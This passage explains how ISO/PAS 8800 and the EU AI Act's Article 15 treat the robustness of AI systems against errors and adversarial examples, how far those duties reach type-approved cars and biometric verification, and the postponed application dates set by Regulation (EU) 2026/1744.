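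ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It gives developers a framework for finding and reducing errors in AI components that could make a vehicle behave dangerously. The framework includes errors that no attacker caused, so it suits failures triggered by shadows, emergency lights and striped fences. The document is a technical specification, not a law, and manufacturers can use it alongside ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering.

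### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. It also requires their developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

However, most of these duties don't apply directly to type-approved cars. The vehicle-approval laws are listed in section B of the Act's Annex I, and only the few provisions named in Article 2(2) apply to products in that section. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains this for machinery, which the 2026 amendment moved to section B. Article 15 may still affect cars indirectly, because the European Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future approval rules for AI safety components.

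Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a watchlist, where the law permits it. The entry excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Unlocking a phone, comparing a traveller with their passport and checking a bank customer's identity normally involve only this one-to-one comparison. This entry therefore doesn't bring them under Article 15, although an attacker would benefit most from impersonation in these uses.

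The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under section A of Annex I. A watchlist system can therefore come under Article 15 from December 2027. Type-approved cars are in section B, so the 2028 date doesn't bring them under Article 15.
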